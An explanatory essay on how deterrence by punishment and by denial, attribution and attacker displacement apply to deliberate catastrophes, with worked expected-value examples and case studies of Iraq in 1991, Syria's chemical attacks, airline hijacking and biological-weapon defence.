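# Deterrence and attribution as defences against deliberate catastrophe

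## Why can attackers be deterred when natural hazards cannot?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack by changing what they expect to gain or lose from attacking. It is best known from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to answer a nuclear attack with another, but police forces and tax offices practise it too. A patrol car at the roadside, for example, makes drivers slow down without stopping them. Deterrence matters to the study of global catastrophes because some of the worst imagined, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, could begin with somebody's decision. It cannot prevent an asteroid strike, because there is nobody to persuade.

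### The three defence layers

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection for humanity. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, for example by containing an epidemic while it is still local. If response fails, humanity may still survive through resilience, because people live all over the planet, some have several years of stored food, and even a few survivors might rebuild. Each layer can stop a disaster that got past the one before, though the borders between them are fuzzy.

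They then sort risks by origin, since the origin determines how a risk gets past prevention. Natural risks need no human involvement. When a fairly small group sets off the disaster, the risk is "unseen" if the group did not know of the possible harm, an "accident" if it foresaw the harm but did not want it, and a *malicious risk* if it wanted to do widespread damage, even without wanting human extinction. A group counts as small up to around a hundred thousand or a million people, so a company or a military unit falls well within the limit. They call it conflict risk when far larger numbers of people take part in deliberate harm, as in wars and genocides.

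Threats can reduce malicious risk and conflict risk, because in both cases somebody foresees the harm and chooses it. They may also make people more careful to avoid accidents. They do not reduce unseen risk, because the people involved do not know there is anything to refrain from.

The authors write the probability that a given risk ends in extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. For deliberate attacks it helps to split c in two. Let λ be the number of attempts per year and s the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe. As long as the numbers are small, the yearly chance of extinction is roughly

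λ × s × g × e

and the yearly chance of a global catastrophe is the same product without e. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody makes a serious attempt once every ten years, that one attempt in ten causes a catastrophe, and that one such catastrophe in twenty goes global. That gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000 each year. If half of the would-be attackers think better of it, the figure drops to one in 4,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues stress that relative changes are what count: halving any one factor halves the product. Halving the number of attempts is therefore worth exactly as much as halving the chance that an outbreak escapes control.

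Deterrence works by lowering λ. For an asteroid, λ is the rate at which large rocks arrive on a collision course, and no threat of punishment changes it. A deflection mission can lower s, and food stocks can lower e. Natural outbreaks are less clear-cut, because human behaviour affects how often they start. A government might fine people who trade in wild animals, and this might reduce the number of outbreaks, but it would do so by changing the traders' behaviour, not the virus's.

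### Punishment, denial, attribution and credibility

*Deterrence by punishment* works by threatening to penalise attackers afterwards, as a parking fine deters illegal parking. *Deterrence by denial* works through defences that make an attack look unlikely to achieve its aim, as a heavy lock deters a bicycle thief. Denial can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is, but punishment requires identifying them, just as a warden needs a number plate to issue a fine.

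*Attribution* means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack, with a stated degree of confidence. After a hit-and-run, a witness who wrote down the whole number plate supports a much firmer accusation than one who remembers a blue hatchback. Freedman (2021), in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, notes that it may be hard to say who was responsible for the actions of proxy forces or for cyber-operations. Denial can still work in these cases, because a defender can protect whatever an attacker might target. Punishment is harder because the defender must identify the guilty party accurately and then find an appropriate sanction.

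*Credibility* is the attacker's belief that the threatened punishment would follow. Threats lose credibility when they are never carried out, just as a child who is often told the holiday will be cancelled, but goes every year, discounts the next warning. How frightening the defender thinks its threats are matters little. Mazarr goes further in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), arguing that the value of any step meant to make an attack worse for the attacker depends entirely on how it affects the potential attacker's perceptions.

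### Stopping, deterring and compelling

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from plain force. He observed that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies because it does not require them to do anything. A threat works only on someone who can suffer or has something to lose. Prison can serve either purpose. Schelling told the two apart by what would count as success, which is many prisoners if the aim is to keep criminals off the streets and few if the aim is to frighten people out of crime.

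Denial falls on both sides of this line, since a capability to deny is, as Mazarr puts it, a capability to defend. A guard at the door of a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens lowers s by turning intruders away. The guard also lowers λ if people who hear about the security decide not to break in. Only this second effect is deterrence, and it requires that would-be intruders know, or at least suspect, that the guard is there.

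Schelling's examples show that a threat works only under certain conditions. The person threatened has to understand the threat and be able to control himself, which is why it is useless to threaten a new puppy with a beating for wetting the floor. He also has to value something that the threat puts at risk. A driver at a crossroads can make another driver give way by risking a collision, but this fails if the other vehicle is empty. Finally, the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. If each enjoyed the other's pain above everything else, they would have no bargain to strike and would just go on hurting each other.

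The harm also has to depend on what the attacker does. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling points out that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with the assurance that stopping will prevent the shot. At home, the vague threat of his anger was making some impression on one of his children until another remarked that "Daddy's mad already", which meant that behaving could no longer prevent it. An asteroid meets none of these conditions, while most states and most criminals meet all of them. The hard cases are attackers who meet only some.

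Schelling distinguished deterrence from *compellence*, the use of threats to make someone act rather than refrain from acting. A driver who parks across a lane deters others from using it. He can stay there all day, and a crash happens only if someone else chooses to drive into him. To make a parked car move by driving at it, a driver has to go too fast to stop and hope the other driver gets out of the way in time. Someone making a compellent threat must set a deadline and decide how much compliance is enough, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely.

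In Schelling's view, getting an opponent to stop something already under way partly resembles compellence. A threat that keeps a state from starting a covert weapons programme (one it hides and denies) is deterrence, but a demand that the state dismantle an existing programme is harder to enforce, even if the penalty is the same.

### Planning against chance and against choice

An attacker who can weigh up a threat can also study the defences and adapt to them, which a natural hazard cannot do. A terrorist group that learns of tighter screening at one airport can choose another airport, use another method or wait until another year, which researchers call displacement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for cases in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everybody. They note that such an actor can also undermine the last layer of defence, by anticipating people's plans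 for survival and responding to them. A shelter that would keep its occupants alive after an asteroid impact may not protect them from someone who is looking for it.

The factors in the product above are then no longer independent. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a similar formula for terrorism, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequences. An analyst who holds the threat fixed while lowering the vulnerability of one site will miss the attacks that move elsewhere. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, argue that traditional risk analysis in general leaves out adaptation and so may overestimate what defences achieve. But if a defence deters some attackers altogether, an analyst who holds the threat fixed also misses part of its value.

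Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out mathematically how much this matters for a budget. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, a follow-up by Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), sets out the model. Site i would suffer damage bᵢ if struck without protection, and each unit of money spent there reduces the damage by aᵢ until none is left. The defender chooses the spending xᵢ at each site within a fixed total.

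A natural hazard strikes site i with a fixed probability πᵢ, so the defender minimises the expected damage, the sum of πᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢxᵢ) over all sites. Each unit of money spent at site i reduces expected damage by πᵢaᵢ, so the defender should completely protect the site where that number is highest before moving on to the next. An attacker who wants to do the most damage will strike the site where the remaining damage, bᵢ − aᵢxᵢ, is largest, so the defender minimises that maximum. The defender should spend first on the site with the most to lose until its remaining damage falls to the level of the second-highest site, then on both together, and so on down the list.

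An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Three towns, A, B and C, stand to lose 100, 80 and 50. The budget is 60, and each unit spent prevents one unit of damage. If a flood comes, it has a 10% chance of hitting A, a 20% chance of hitting B and a 70% chance of hitting C. The attacker picks whichever town has the most left to lose.

| Plan | Spending on A, B, C | Expected damage from a flood | Damage from the attacker |
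|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the flood | 0, 10, 50 | 24 | 100 |
| Best against the attacker | 40, 20, 0 | 53 | 60 |
| In proportion to possible loss | 26, 21, 13 | 45 | 74 |

The flood plan protects C completely and leaves A unprotected. That is sensible when floods rarely reach A, but disastrous against an attacker who can choose to strike there. The plan against the attacker gives nothing to C, where most floods would strike. The proportional split is not the best plan for either threat, which is consistent with what Golany and colleagues found: neither of their optimal policies matches the proportional rule that people commonly use.

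Not every terrorist calculates like this. Shan and Zhuang modelled an attacker who is strategic with some probability and otherwise strikes according to fixed odds. They used figures for 47 US urban areas, with the $675 million of federal security grants for 2004 as the budget. Planning for a strategic attacker was generally the better choice, even when the attacker was considerably more likely to be non-strategic. The three-town example gives a similar result. A defender who prepares for a strategist but meets a random striker, with the same odds as the flood, loses 29 more than necessary (53 instead of 24). One who prepares for random strikes but meets a strategist loses 40 more (100 instead of 60). Planning for a strategist therefore gives the lower expected loss whenever the chance of meeting one is above about 42%.

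These models are less helpful on deterrence itself. Shan and Zhuang say they did not consider the possibility of deterring the adversary, and they fix the total probability of attack. In the 2012 model, the attacker can choose not to attack but never gains anything by holding back. The results are about limiting the harm from someone who has already decided to attack, and they do not change λ.

### Blame and concealment

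Punishment gives people a reason to hide what they do, a problem that does not arise with asteroids. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard culpability as an important incentive to avoid risky activities, and they expect prevention to improve if creating or hiding a catastrophic risk becomes more blameworthy. But they warn that blame also often motivates concealment, which can create risks or make existing ones worse.

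*Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (Chernov and Sornette, 2015) examines about 25 cases, including Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas disaster, the Challenger space shuttle and the SARS outbreak. *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes* (Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) finds the same pattern in major industrial accidents, where workers on the site knew the situation was dangerous but nobody dared to tell the people who could have authorised action.

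Hardly any of this is about deliberate attack, and we cannot tell from a collection of disasters how often fear of blame made somebody careful enough to prevent one. Still, the mechanism seems likely to apply to attacks too. A laboratory that expects ruin if it admits to a leak has a reason to keep quiet during the first days of an outbreak, when containment is easiest, so a harsher penalty could both reduce the number of leaks and raise g. A deliberate attacker has at least as strong a reason to hide their role and more time to plan how. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that accountability has to be effectively enforceable, which after a secret attack depends on whether anyone can find out who did it.

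## When does a threat of punishment hold an attacker back?

An attacker who takes a threat seriously has to compare what the attack might bring with what it might cost. In the simplest version of that calculation, attacking pays when

s × B > a × r × C

Here s is now the attacker's estimate of the chance that the attack succeeds, and B is what success is worth to them. On the other side, a is the chance that the defender identifies the attacker, r is the chance that punishment then follows, and C is the harm that punishment would do to the attacker. *Deterrence theory* gives the standard inequality, which has a single probability in place of a and r. Splitting that probability separates the work of investigators, which affects a, from the resolve of governments, which affects r.

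Suppose B is 100, C is 400, s is 0.5 and r is 0.4. The attack is then worth 50 on average. If a is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 400 = 80, and the attacker holds back. If a is 0.2, the expected loss falls to 32 and the attacker goes ahead, although the punishment is as harsh as before. The expected gain and loss are equal when a is about 0.31.

Doubling C raises the expected loss as much as doubling a or r. With a at 0.2, a penalty of 800 would raise the expected loss to 64 and stop the attack. But people do not seem to give the three factors equal weight. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviewed research on crime and concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. States differ from criminals, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a defender who seldom identifies the attacker can compensate with a very severe penalty.

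Some governments still rely on the threat of terrible penalties. *Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Russia reserve the right to answer certain non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. Siegmann objects that nuclear deterrence depends on identifying the attacker quickly, which is harder after a biological attack. In the inequality, a very large C multiplies a small a.

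### Making a threat believable

Punishing an attacker usually harms the defender in some way too, and it cannot undo the attack. An attacker may therefore reasonably wonder whether the defender would retaliate, above all if retaliation could start a larger war. For this reason, the political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose theory Yamashita applies to the Western alliance in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, thought it easier to believe a threat of denial, which means fighting off the attack. A defender has an obvious interest in doing so, and the attacker can judge the prospects largely by counting forces, whereas judging a threat of punishment means guessing at the defender's intentions. Under what Snyder called the "stability-instability paradox", two states that can destroy each other cannot easily persuade each other that they would do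 so over something small, which may leave room for smaller attacks.

Schelling's remedy was for the side making the threat to commit itself, so that backing down would be damaging or impossible. His best-known example was the American garrison in West Berlin. It was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but its destruction would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) lists other devices, including commanders burning their own ships on landing and leaders making threats in public, where retreat is embarrassing.

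Reputation can make retaliation worthwhile if future attackers are watching, even if it would not be worthwhile as a response to today's attack alone. Both commitment and reputation raise r, provided the attacker notices them.

They can also backfire by making punishment look unavoidable, as it did to Schelling's children once he was already angry. Let q be the chance, in the attacker's mind, that the same punishment will come even if they hold back. Attacking then pays when

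s × B > (a × r − q) × C

In the example with a at 0.5, the product a × r is 0.2 and the threat has a weight of 80. If the attacker believes it has a one-in-ten chance of being punished even if it doesn't attack, the weight drops to (0.2 − 0.1) × 400 = 40. This is less than the expected gain of 50, so the attack goes ahead.

Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a government's threat more credible tend to make its promise not to punish a target that complies less credible. The target may also have several quarrels with the same government, or several enemies who can punish it independently, so giving way to one demand may bring no relief from the rest. Pauly found that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contained on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Most of his evidence, however, concerns compellence (threats meant to make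 a target change its behaviour) rather than deterrence.

### Iraq in 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. On 9 January 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and hinted that using these weapons might bring nuclear retaliation. Baker also carried a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. The Qatari newspaper The Peninsula quotes the letter's warning that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields.

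Iraq went on to fire missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but with conventional warheads. *FAS's Gulf War Non-Use of Chemical Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the coalition found no chemical rounds among the munitions it captured, and senior Iraqi officers under interrogation all denied any intention to use them. *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997), however, collects wartime reports that Saddam had authorised front-line commanders to use chemical weapons, including a British signals officer's account of hearing the order. Such an order would not prove that anybody fired the weapons, and most accounts treat them as unused.

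The best evidence that fear of retaliation mattered comes from Iraqi records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. *Iraq versus the United States* draws on several hundred pages of them. In October 1990 an Iraqi committee studied what a 20-kiloton nuclear bomb would do to Baghdad, and in December the authorities rehearsed evacuating a suburb. Aziz warned colleagues in November that chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". In mid-January Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would use its other warheads only in return for those its enemies used.

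Aziz's warning came about two months before Baker's, so the Iraqis had drawn this conclusion for themselves. The American arsenal seems to have influenced them more than the message in Geneva. Bush had privately rejected nuclear retaliation even for a chemical or biological attack, and the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in October that the military had no plans for it, so the real r may have been close to zero. Iraqi leaders evidently thought it was higher, and with a penalty this severe, their estimate did not need to be much higher to deter them. If identification is certain and C is 4,000, a 2% chance of retaliation gives an expected loss of 80, the same as in the first example.

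Iraq set fire to the oil fields even though the warning in Bush's letter also covered them. The captured records suggest that Iraqi leaders did so because they valued the smoke as cover against aircraft, and that looser control also played a part. Saddam let a local commander decide when to blow up one installation near the Saudi border, but he probably kept the decision to use chemical weapons on the battlefield for himself. The warning thus failed where the military gain was immediate and a nuclear reply presumably seemed less likely.

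At The Washington Institute in 2010, David Palkki, then deputy director of the archive that held the captured records, went through the three usual explanations for Iraq's restraint.

- **Nuclear retaliation.** Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if Iraq did not use chemical ones, so restraint did not guarantee safety.
- **Regime change.** Some analysts think he feared that a chemical attack would turn a war for Kuwait into a war against his government. But he had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to topple him.
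- **Technical trouble.** The head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Saddam in January 1991 that the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and the missile attacks showed that Iraq could deliver them.

Palkki concluded that deterrence had succeeded, but through a mixture of causes that even these three together do not fully cover. His first two objections amount to saying that q was high. They weaken the case for deterrence but don't defeat it, because deterrence depends on the difference between a × r and q, and Aziz plainly thought that chemical weapons would make a nuclear strike more likely. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, also used captured records but was more sceptical, concluding that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in Iraq's decision not to use such weapons against Israel.

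### Syria from 2012 to 2018

Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons repeatedly in the civil war that began in 2011. Assad and his ally Russia denied it (a later section explains how investigators established responsibility). The United States blamed him and tried threats, a negotiated disarmament and two rounds of air strikes.

| American action | What followed |
|---|---|
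| August 2012: President Obama calls chemical weapons use a "red line" | August 2013: a mass-casualty sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus |
| September 2013: Obama threatens air strikes, then accepts a disarmament deal with Russia | Syria gives up its declared stocks by August 2014, but reports of chlorine attacks begin by that April; sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017 |
| April 2017: President Trump orders missile strikes | A lull of several months, chlorine attacks in early 2018, then an attack on Douma in April that kills at least 40 civilians |
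| April 2018: the United States, Britain and France strike together | About a year without a reported sarin or chlorine attack, then an alleged chlorine attack on 19 May 2019 |

Chemical attacks in Syria continued on a large scale despite the threats. *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a study by the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute, counted at least 336 during the war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. Roughly 90% came after the Ghouta crisis of August 2013. That share does not by itself show that attacks became more frequent, because the study covers more than five years after Ghouta, while only one year passed between Obama's warning and Ghouta.

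The strikes may have delayed further chemical attacks. *Assad Chemical Attack Shows Failure of U.S. Deterrence* (2018), from the Washington think tank FDD, credits the 2017 strike with holding Assad back for several months. He then tested American resolve with chlorine attacks that drew no response. EA WorldView argued more optimistically that the strikes had restored deterrence, as there had been no sarin attacks since 2017 or chlorine attacks since 2018.

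If Washington was right about the May 2019 incident, the second half of that claim no longer held. Nobody had independently confirmed the attack at the time, and reports disagree on the harm. Al-Bab (2019) mentions four injured rebel fighters, while Arms Control Association's *U.S. Alleges New Syrian Chlorine Attack* cites an American intelligence assessment of at least four deaths. Within days of the incident, the State Department repeated its threat to respond. In September, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo formally blamed Assad and vowed that the attack would not go unchallenged. He also announced $4.5 million for the international chemical weapons inspectorate, according to CNN (2019), but Good Morning America (2019) reported that he would not say what else might follow.

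Repeated threats did little to deter Assad's chemical attacks. *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Quillen, 2026) reviews a book of the same name by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf, who argue that American policy concentrated on looking resolute and neglected what Assad wanted. In their account, he wanted to stay in power and feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an air strike. An article in Small Wars Journal similarly describes chemical attacks as acts of desperation by a regime that was losing ground, and judges that the regime thought them worth the limited strikes they provoked.

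This means that B in the inequality was very large. With s at 0.5 and an expected loss of 80, attacking is worthwhile once B exceeds 160, and a ruler fighting for survival may value success far more than that. Assurance was also weak, because Obama had called for Assad to go and could hardly promise that restraint would keep Assad in office. Assad also knew that Libya's Muammar Qaddafi had given up his weapons programmes and that NATO had later helped to overthrow him.

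The disarmament deal of 2013 fits this account surprisingly well. Compellence is normally harder than deterrence, yet Assad surrendered most of his arsenal under threat of attack. Moran and colleagues attribute this to Russia's backing, which convinced him that he could comply and still keep power. However, he kept some of his stocks and learned that chlorine rarely provoked a military response. Until Douma, only sarin carried a serious risk of air strikes, so r was low for chlorine, and most attackers would have recognised this.

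Quillen's complaint about the book's explanation is fair. The explanation draws on three factors (credibility, motives and assurance), and one of them nearly always fits the outcome. If the only evidence that Assad felt threatened is that he used sarin, the theory cannot predict when he would use it again.

### Why success is hard to prove

Everyone can see the attack when deterrence fails, but the absence of an attack can mean either that the threat worked or that nobody meant to attack. Calling a threat successful is therefore a claim about what the target would have done without it, as Pauly notes of coercion generally.

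A year without an attack is weak evidence that a threat of punishment works. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a threat works at 50%. The chance of an attack within the year is 5% if the threat works and 30% if it makes no difference. A year without an attack should raise the observer's confidence only to about 58%, because such a year was likely either way. An attack should lower it to about 14%.

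Pauly cites estimates that American threats have worked 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. These rates are inconclusive because governments tend to issue explicit threats when someone already seems inclined to defy them, so the counts include many difficult cases. They also leave out states that never planned an attack because they assumed retaliation would follow.

The attacker's own testimony is of limited help. Saddam kept his chemical weapons partly to deter a nuclear attack and a march on Baghdad, and he later concluded that this had worked, according to MTV Lebanon (2013). But Bush had already ruled out a nuclear attack. Without American accounts of Bush's decision, an Iraqi historian could have argued plausibly that chemical weapons had saved Baghdad from destruction.

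When rebels overthrew Assad in late 2024, he did not use chemical weapons to stop them. Moran and colleagues doubt that deterrence was the reason, since Washington was not threatening to punish chemical attacks at the time. They point instead to the speed of the collapse and the weakness of his army. Quillen thinks the episode fits poorly with the view that Assad turned to these weapons when his rule was in danger. If Washington had issued a warning that autumn, observers would probably have credited it for his restraint.

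## Can strong defences discourage an attack?

Deterrence by denial reduces the attacker's expected gain. In the earlier example, an attack with an expected gain of 50 went ahead because weak attribution had cut the attacker's expected loss to 32. Suppose that, because of better defences, the attacker believes the chance of success, s, is only 0.3. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 100 = 30, slightly less than the expected loss, so the attacker holds back. Better defences have restored deterrence even though attribution is still weak.

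Without any threat of punishment, the same defences might not be enough, since a 30% chance of winning something is better than nothing. But an attack costs money, time and people even when nobody punishes it. If k is that cost, attacking pays when

s × B > a × r × C + k

With k at 10 and no punishment, the defender has to bring s below 0.1 to deter an attack. If the attacker also expects to lose 32 through punishment, bringing s below 0.42 is enough. Moderate defences can therefore deter an attacker who fears punishment, but deterring one who doesn't takes very strong defences.

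### Visible and hidden defences

A defence deters only people who know or suspect that it is there. If secret defences cut an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3 but the attacker still believes it is 0.5, the attack goes ahead, though it is less likely to succeed. A dummy security camera, by contrast, lowers a thief's estimate of success without making theft any harder.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides resources among several locations and an attacker who chooses where to strike. In the model, the defender does better by making the allocation public than by keeping it secret. Secrecy also has advantages, since heavy spending on one site may alert attackers to its weakness. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation* (2010) reviews the case for hiding or misrepresenting defences.

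Some of the best real-world evidence comes from aircraft hijacking, which was common around 1970. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed 826 attempts worldwide up to 1985. In January 1972 the US aviation regulator ordered tighter screening of passengers and baggage, using methods such as behavioural profiles and identity checks, but the rate of new attempts on flights from American airports did not fall. In early 1973 the airports installed metal detectors, and police officers took up posts at the checkpoints. The rate then fell by about 80%, according to the study's estimates.

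Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers noticed the metal detectors but not the earlier screening. Their figures allow another explanation, which is that hijackers ignored the 1972 screening rules because the rules didn't work. Those rules had no measurable effect on whether hijackings succeeded, whereas after the 1973 measures the estimated chance of success on flights from American airports dropped from 30% to 5%. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers, so fear of punishment may explain part of the fall.

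Hijackers also seem to have learned from what happened to others. Several successes in quick succession raised the rate of new attempts, but a cluster of attempts alone did not. A hidden defence might therefore start to deter attackers once it has foiled a few attacks and the news has spread.

A defender can also publicise a defence while concealing where it is. LoJack is a small tracking device hidden in a car so that police can find the car if it is stolen. Thieves know that some cars have one but cannot tell which. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* contrasts LoJack with barbed wire and deadbolts, which may send the burglar next door. Because thieves cannot see the device, it does not make its owner's car less likely to be targeted than others, and any fall in theft benefits all car owners. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*,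 car theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other things may have contributed to those falls, and LoJack also makes thieves easier to catch, so this is not a pure case of denial. Air marshals create the same uncertainty for hijackers by travelling on only some flights.

### Where the attackers go instead

An attacker deterred from one target may attack another instead. Suppose the attacker in the example could also strike a second target, worth 80, with a 50% chance of success and the same expected punishment. At first the attacker prefers the original target, which offers an expected net gain of 50 − 32 = 18, compared with 40 − 32 = 8 for the second. Once the defender cuts s to 0.3 at the original target, attacking it brings an expected net loss of 2, so the attacker switches to the second. If the defender's loss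 from a successful attack equals the target's value to the attacker, the expected damage falls from 50 to 40.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for this kind of displacement in quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They estimated how types of attack rose and fell together, and tested whether each type became more or less frequent when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. In the long run, fortifying American embassies led to fewer sieges and more assassinations. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, add that diplomats faced more attacks once they left the embassy grounds.

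Displacement can leave people worse off. Hijackings and kidnappings both offer terrorists ransom, prisoner releases and publicity, so one can readily replace the other, but Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. Hijackers also found ways around the detectors. Some smuggled plastic guns aboard, and around 1980 people seeking asylum in Cuba threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was flammable. A new defence may therefore change the estimate of s only until somebody finds a way past it.

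Displacement to other kinds of attack may have cancelled much or all of the benefit. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a 2006 meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, and the combined effect was not statistically significant.

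These figures are less reliable than they look, because four of the five studies used data from the same two decades and so hardly count as independent confirmation. The studies also count incidents, which is a poor measure of how many people were hurt. In its summary of counter-terrorism research, Public Safety Canada notes an almost complete lack of high-quality evaluations. In ordinary crime prevention, displacement is far from inevitable, and crime often falls at nearby unprotected places.

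The hijackers' motives probably explain much of the disagreement. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that the new measures prevented between 41 and 67 American hijackings from 1973 to 1976, a period in which 11 took place. Many hijackers of that period only wanted to get to Cuba, so kidnapping a diplomat was no substitute, but a terrorist group that wanted hostages had plenty of other ways to take them. Displacement also depends on how easily attackers can move. Gonzalez-Navarro points out in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities* that if criminals are highly mobile, a crackdown in one place simply produces crime in another.

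For the same reason, the defender in the model by Bier and colleagues sometimes prefers to leave a site vulnerable even when protecting it would cost nothing. Protecting a minor site can push the attacker towards a major one. Measures that make every kind of attack harder, such as infiltrating the group, do not have this drawback.

### Attackers who fear only failure

A suicide bomber has little reason to fear prison, but may still care a great deal whether the bomb goes off. The form of the inequality that Dugan and colleagues use is helpful here, because the attacker pays a price only if the attempt fails. If F is the cost of failure, attacking pays when

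s × B > (1 − s) × F

F can include wasted money, dead followers and public humiliation as well as arrest. Suppose B is 100 and F is 50. If s is 0.5, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 25, so the attack goes ahead. If s is 0.3, the expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 35, so the attacker holds back even though no one has made a threat. In this version, stronger defences both reduce the expected gain and increase the expected loss, since they make success less likely and failure more likely.

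The hijacking data offer a partial test. Dugan and colleagues expected terrorists to respond less than other hijackers to the 1973 measures, and they concluded that the measures had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. But the study does not show that terrorists ignore the risk of failure. The estimated rate of terrorist attempts still fell by about 47%, compared with 63% for other hijackings. The estimate for terrorists is very imprecise because it rests on only 123 cases, and a 95% interval calculated from the study's figures runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two groups only weakly supports their hypothesis. Just five of the terrorist hijackings in the data on success began in the United States, where the detectors were first introduced, so most terrorists may not have faced the new defences straight away.

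It is also hard to know what a terrorist would regard as failure. The official American definition that Dugan and colleagues used counts a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reach their destination and nobody arrests or kills them on landing. By that standard, the attacks of 11 September 2001 failed. A group that mainly wants attention might be satisfied with getting a weapon past the checkpoint, even if its members die minutes later. Denial works only if the defence stops attackers from getting what they want and failure leaves them worse off. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo kept trying to make biological weapons for years despite repeated failures.

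### Can defences make biological weapons useless?

Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, apply the idea to a biological attack that could kill millions. Both had worked at the Pentagon, Weber as the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. They want the United States to become so good at stopping outbreaks that a state would see no point in starting one.

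Under the plan, laboratories would routinely sequence genetic material, including from waste water at military bases and around large cities, to detect an unusual pathogen before people develop symptoms. Tests would follow quickly; South Korea developed a COVID-19 test in two weeks. Protective equipment, antibiotics and existing vaccines would limit the damage while manufacturers produced a new vaccine. One COVID-19 vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more.

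Would-be attackers also have to know about these defences. From 2011 to 2015, American and South Korean forces rehearsed their response to a North Korean biological attack in joint exercises called Able Response. Parthemore and Weber say the aim was partly to make North Korea's leaders doubt that an attack would be worth it. They recommend more such exercises, and a public statement that the United States has the tools to stop biological threats and intends to use them.

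Most of these measures would be useful even if nobody planned an attack, because natural outbreaks require the same tests, masks and vaccines. In the terms of the first section, they lower g, the chance that an outbreak goes global, whatever its origin. They also still help if deterrence fails, whereas a threat of retaliation does nothing for people who are already infected.

Al Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's centre for deterrence studies, replied about two weeks later in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (Mauroni, 2021). He argued that there are too many possible agents, and too many unprotected American cities, for anyone to convince an enemy that an attack would fail. At the time, regulators had approved vaccines against only two of the top ten biological warfare agents on the government's list, and "early warning" in practice came 24 to 48 hours after the release. He regarded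 Able Response and the American vaccine programme as ways of limiting casualties, and wanted threats of punishment to remain the main deterrent.

Mauroni's standard is stricter than necessary. Defences can deter an attacker who is not sure of failing, as long as the expected gain is smaller than the expected loss. But his point about the number of agents is serious, because it is another case of displacement. If vaccines bring s down to 0.1 for nine pathogens and leave it at 0.5 for a tenth, the attacker will use the tenth. Parthemore and Weber's best answer is that some of their tools work for more than one disease. Sequencing can detect many different pathogens, and manufacturers can adapt the same vaccine technology to a new one. However, an attacker who needs only a few weeks of disruption can cause it long before a vaccine arrives.

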